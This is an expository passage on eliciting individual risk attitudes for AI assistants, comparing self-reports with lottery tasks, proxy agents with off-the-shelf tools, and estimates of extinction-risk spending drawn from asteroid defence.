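An interviewer can also ask people directly how willing they are to take risks, instead of offering them lotteries. Dohmen and colleagues used a survey of 22,019 German adults, nearly all of whom answered this question on a scale from 0, "not at all willing to take risks", to 10, "very willing". To test whether such answers matched people's choices, they asked the same question of a separate representative group of 450 people, who then chose between sure sums and an even chance of €300 or nothing. Each person had a one in seven chance of being paid. Those who described themselves as more willing to take risks required larger sure sums to give up the lottery, even after adjustment for age, sex, income and many other characteristics.

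In the main survey, the general question also predicted who owned shares, worked for themselves, played sports or smoked. It was the best all-round predictor, but questions about particular areas of life did better within their own area. For example, the question about health risks was the best predictor of smoking. Answers for different areas typically correlated at about 0.5, and a single common factor accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation.

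Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, also found a general factor in 39 measures of risk-taking. According to the University of Basel's account of the study, this factor was stable over six months, but measures based on experimental tasks agreed poorly with one another and with other kinds of measure.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people in the largest comparison, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that does not come from random error. Reliability averaged 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reports of how often people do risky things, and 0.25 for experimental tasks such as lotteries. If errors are independent,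 a researcher would need to average about five such tasks to match the reliability of one self-report.

Even if a self-report and a lottery task measured the same trait, the random error implied by these figures would limit their correlation to about √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. With a large group, a designer can check whether people who call themselves cautious name lower indifference risks on average, but a mismatch for one respondent means very little. A self-report also cannot replace the lottery question, because no formula converts a 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 into a severity ratio.

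### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

In an OpenAI-funded report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues examine how closely an AI system should match a person's attitude to risk. They imagine two people, Nate and Kate, choosing between an excellent restaurant with a 50 per cent chance of a table and a mediocre one that takes bookings. Both value the excellent meal more than twice as much as the mediocre one and agree on the odds, but Nate takes the chance and Kate does not. An assistant that knows only the odds and how they rate the restaurants cannot choose correctly for both of them.

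Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two models for such assistants. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool comes with an attitude to risk that its developer has fixed or tightly limited, and users choose from a menu. The proxy model fits the idea that an assistant should act as its user would, but a proxy for a reckless user acts recklessly, which can harm other people and leave the developer legally and morally responsible. Professionals who act for clients are not usually expected to copy their clients' attitudes to risk; they follow explicit rules and explain what they are doing.

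The choice also depends on what developers can measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues match three ways of training an assistant to different evidence: imitation to records of what people have done, written instructions to what people say about themselves, and preference modelling to choices between options, including lotteries. They conclude that real behaviour is a more valid guide than hypothetical choices, and that general self-reports and track records are more reliable than choices between lotteries. Their evidence includes Holt and Laury's experiments, Dohmen and colleagues' survey, and a review which found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changed with the elicitation method. Bagaïni and colleagues' later estimates support the conclusion about reliability.

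The other sources have weaknesses too. People misremember what they did or describe themselves flatteringly, and records of behaviour often omit the options people rejected. A developer can start with population data and adjust it using the user's own answers. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that defaults based on groups such as men and women can stereotype individuals. They add that giving someone an assistant that is too bold may be worse than giving them one that is too cautious, which would be a reason not to use the average even as a default.

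They therefore propose starting with the general question from the German survey and sorting users into five broad classes. For international flights, the classes might work like this:

| Answer from 0 to 10 | Attitude to risk | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extremely cautious | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | More cautious than average | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Average | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Bolder than average | 2 hours |
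| 9–10 | Extremely bold | 1 hour |

The assistant can then adjust to what the user does and says, but only within the same area, because someone who arrives at the airport at the last minute may still be cautious with a pension. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect this approach to do better than learning alone, but they have not tested it and call for more research. For developers who still want to use lotteries, they recommend coarse questions about realistic decisions in the area where the assistant will work.

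None of this evidence covers catastrophic stakes. The studies concern money, driving, smoking, careers and similar risks, which people face often and usually survive. No one has a track record of accepting or refusing chances of human extinction, so the most valid kind of evidence is missing where a severity ratio matters most. The reliability of self-reports does not make up for this, because a person can give the same answer every year even if it is unrelated to their preferences about pandemics.

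The case for off-the-shelf tools nevertheless seems stronger for catastrophes than for flights. Someone who misses a flight has accepted the risk for themselves, but a pandemic would also kill people who never chose the assistant. It would be hard to justify giving a user a higher limit on that risk because they answered 9 instead of 3. A developer could set one limit on catastrophic risk for everyone and let the classes affect only ordinary decisions. To set that limit, the developer would still have to judge how bad the catastrophe is.

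### What governments spend

Public spending provides a check that is independent of interview answers. Governments price small risks of death using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life. If one of them would also pay $1,000 to avoid a ten-day power cut, this implies that, for that person, dying is 10,000 times as bad as the power cut.

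Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, extends this method to human extinction. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones then models a one-time risk of extinction from AI at the end of a decade. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent, half of it is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is half as large. These figures give no weight to future generations and treat extinction as no worse than the sum of everyone's individual deaths.

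In a reply, Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, asks whether governments behave as if they accepted such values. The test case is defence against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. NASA, the US space agency, set up a planetary defence office in the mid-2010s and in 2022 deliberately changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier's calculation has four steps:

1. An asteroid that might end civilisation strikes about once in 700,000 years, and one that could destroy a city about once in 20,000 years. The United States covers 2 per cent of the Earth's surface, so its yearly risk is 1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000, or about 2.4 in a million.
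2. Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has halved this risk. Over ten years, the reduction is 1.2 in 100,000.
3. With 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 lives on average.
4. The work cost at most about $3 billion, which comes to roughly $0.75 million per life.

Jones's benchmark is $7.5 million, ten times the figure implied by the asteroid spending. It is lower than the usual $10 million because a typical 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the risk arrives in ten years. In the power cut example, the benchmark implies a severity ratio of 7,500 and the asteroid spending implies 750, a gap large enough to change many of a system's decisions.

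The lower figure depends most on the guess that NASA halved the risk. If its work removed only 5 per cent of the risk, the same spending would imply about $7.5 million per life and the gap would disappear. The calculation also treats every asteroid that hits the United States as killing all Americans. If a city-destroying asteroid killed 1 per cent of them, the implied value would rise to about $1.2 million. Chevalier also assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk as much as the last. If the first dollars achieved the most, the next life saved would cost more than the average. Chevalier adds that the 2022 mission may have gone better than its planners expected, and that monitoring will cost more in future.

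Other simplifications make the figure too high. The calculation counts only ten years of benefits and only American lives, although the benefits could last longer and deflecting an asteroid would save lives in every country. Counting more lives would lower the cost per life saved. On balance, Chevalier's conclusion that spending is low by the usual standards seems likely, but the factor of ten is very uncertain.

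People may care a great deal about extinction even when their governments spend little to prevent it. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 60 per cent of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9 per cent thought NASA should not do it. Chevalier suggests that voters may care but be unable to judge how much to spend on so small a probability. Few people could say whether a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million calls for $30 million or $3 billion. Congress told NASA in 2005 to find most of the large asteroids near the Earth, then provided little money for years, apparently without much public protest.

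Free-riding is another possible reason. A country that deflects an asteroid protects all the others, so each has an incentive to let someone else pay. The United States and Europe do almost all the spending, and Europe spends about half as much per person. Counting only American lives already accounts for a government ignoring foreigners, but it doesn't account for a government spending less in the hope that others will spend more. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, because countries that hold back on AI also give up immediate profits.

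It is also possible that people consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths. Some survey answers count against this. Adding up deaths makes extinction only 1.25 times as bad as losing 80 per cent of humanity, but respondents who find extinction uniquely bad put the figure above 2.

The $7.5 million benchmark is also an imperfect measure of severity. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from choices about small risks, so people who overweight small chances of death will seem to value their lives more highly than they do. An uncorrected severity ratio could match this benchmark just because both contain the same distortion.

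An interviewer can try to separate these explanations by asking respondents what their country should spend on asteroid defence. Showing the risk on a logarithmic ladder reduces misunderstanding, and telling respondents that every other country will pay its share removes the reason to free-ride. If people still choose an amount that works out to $0.75 million per life, low spending is more likely to reflect what they want.
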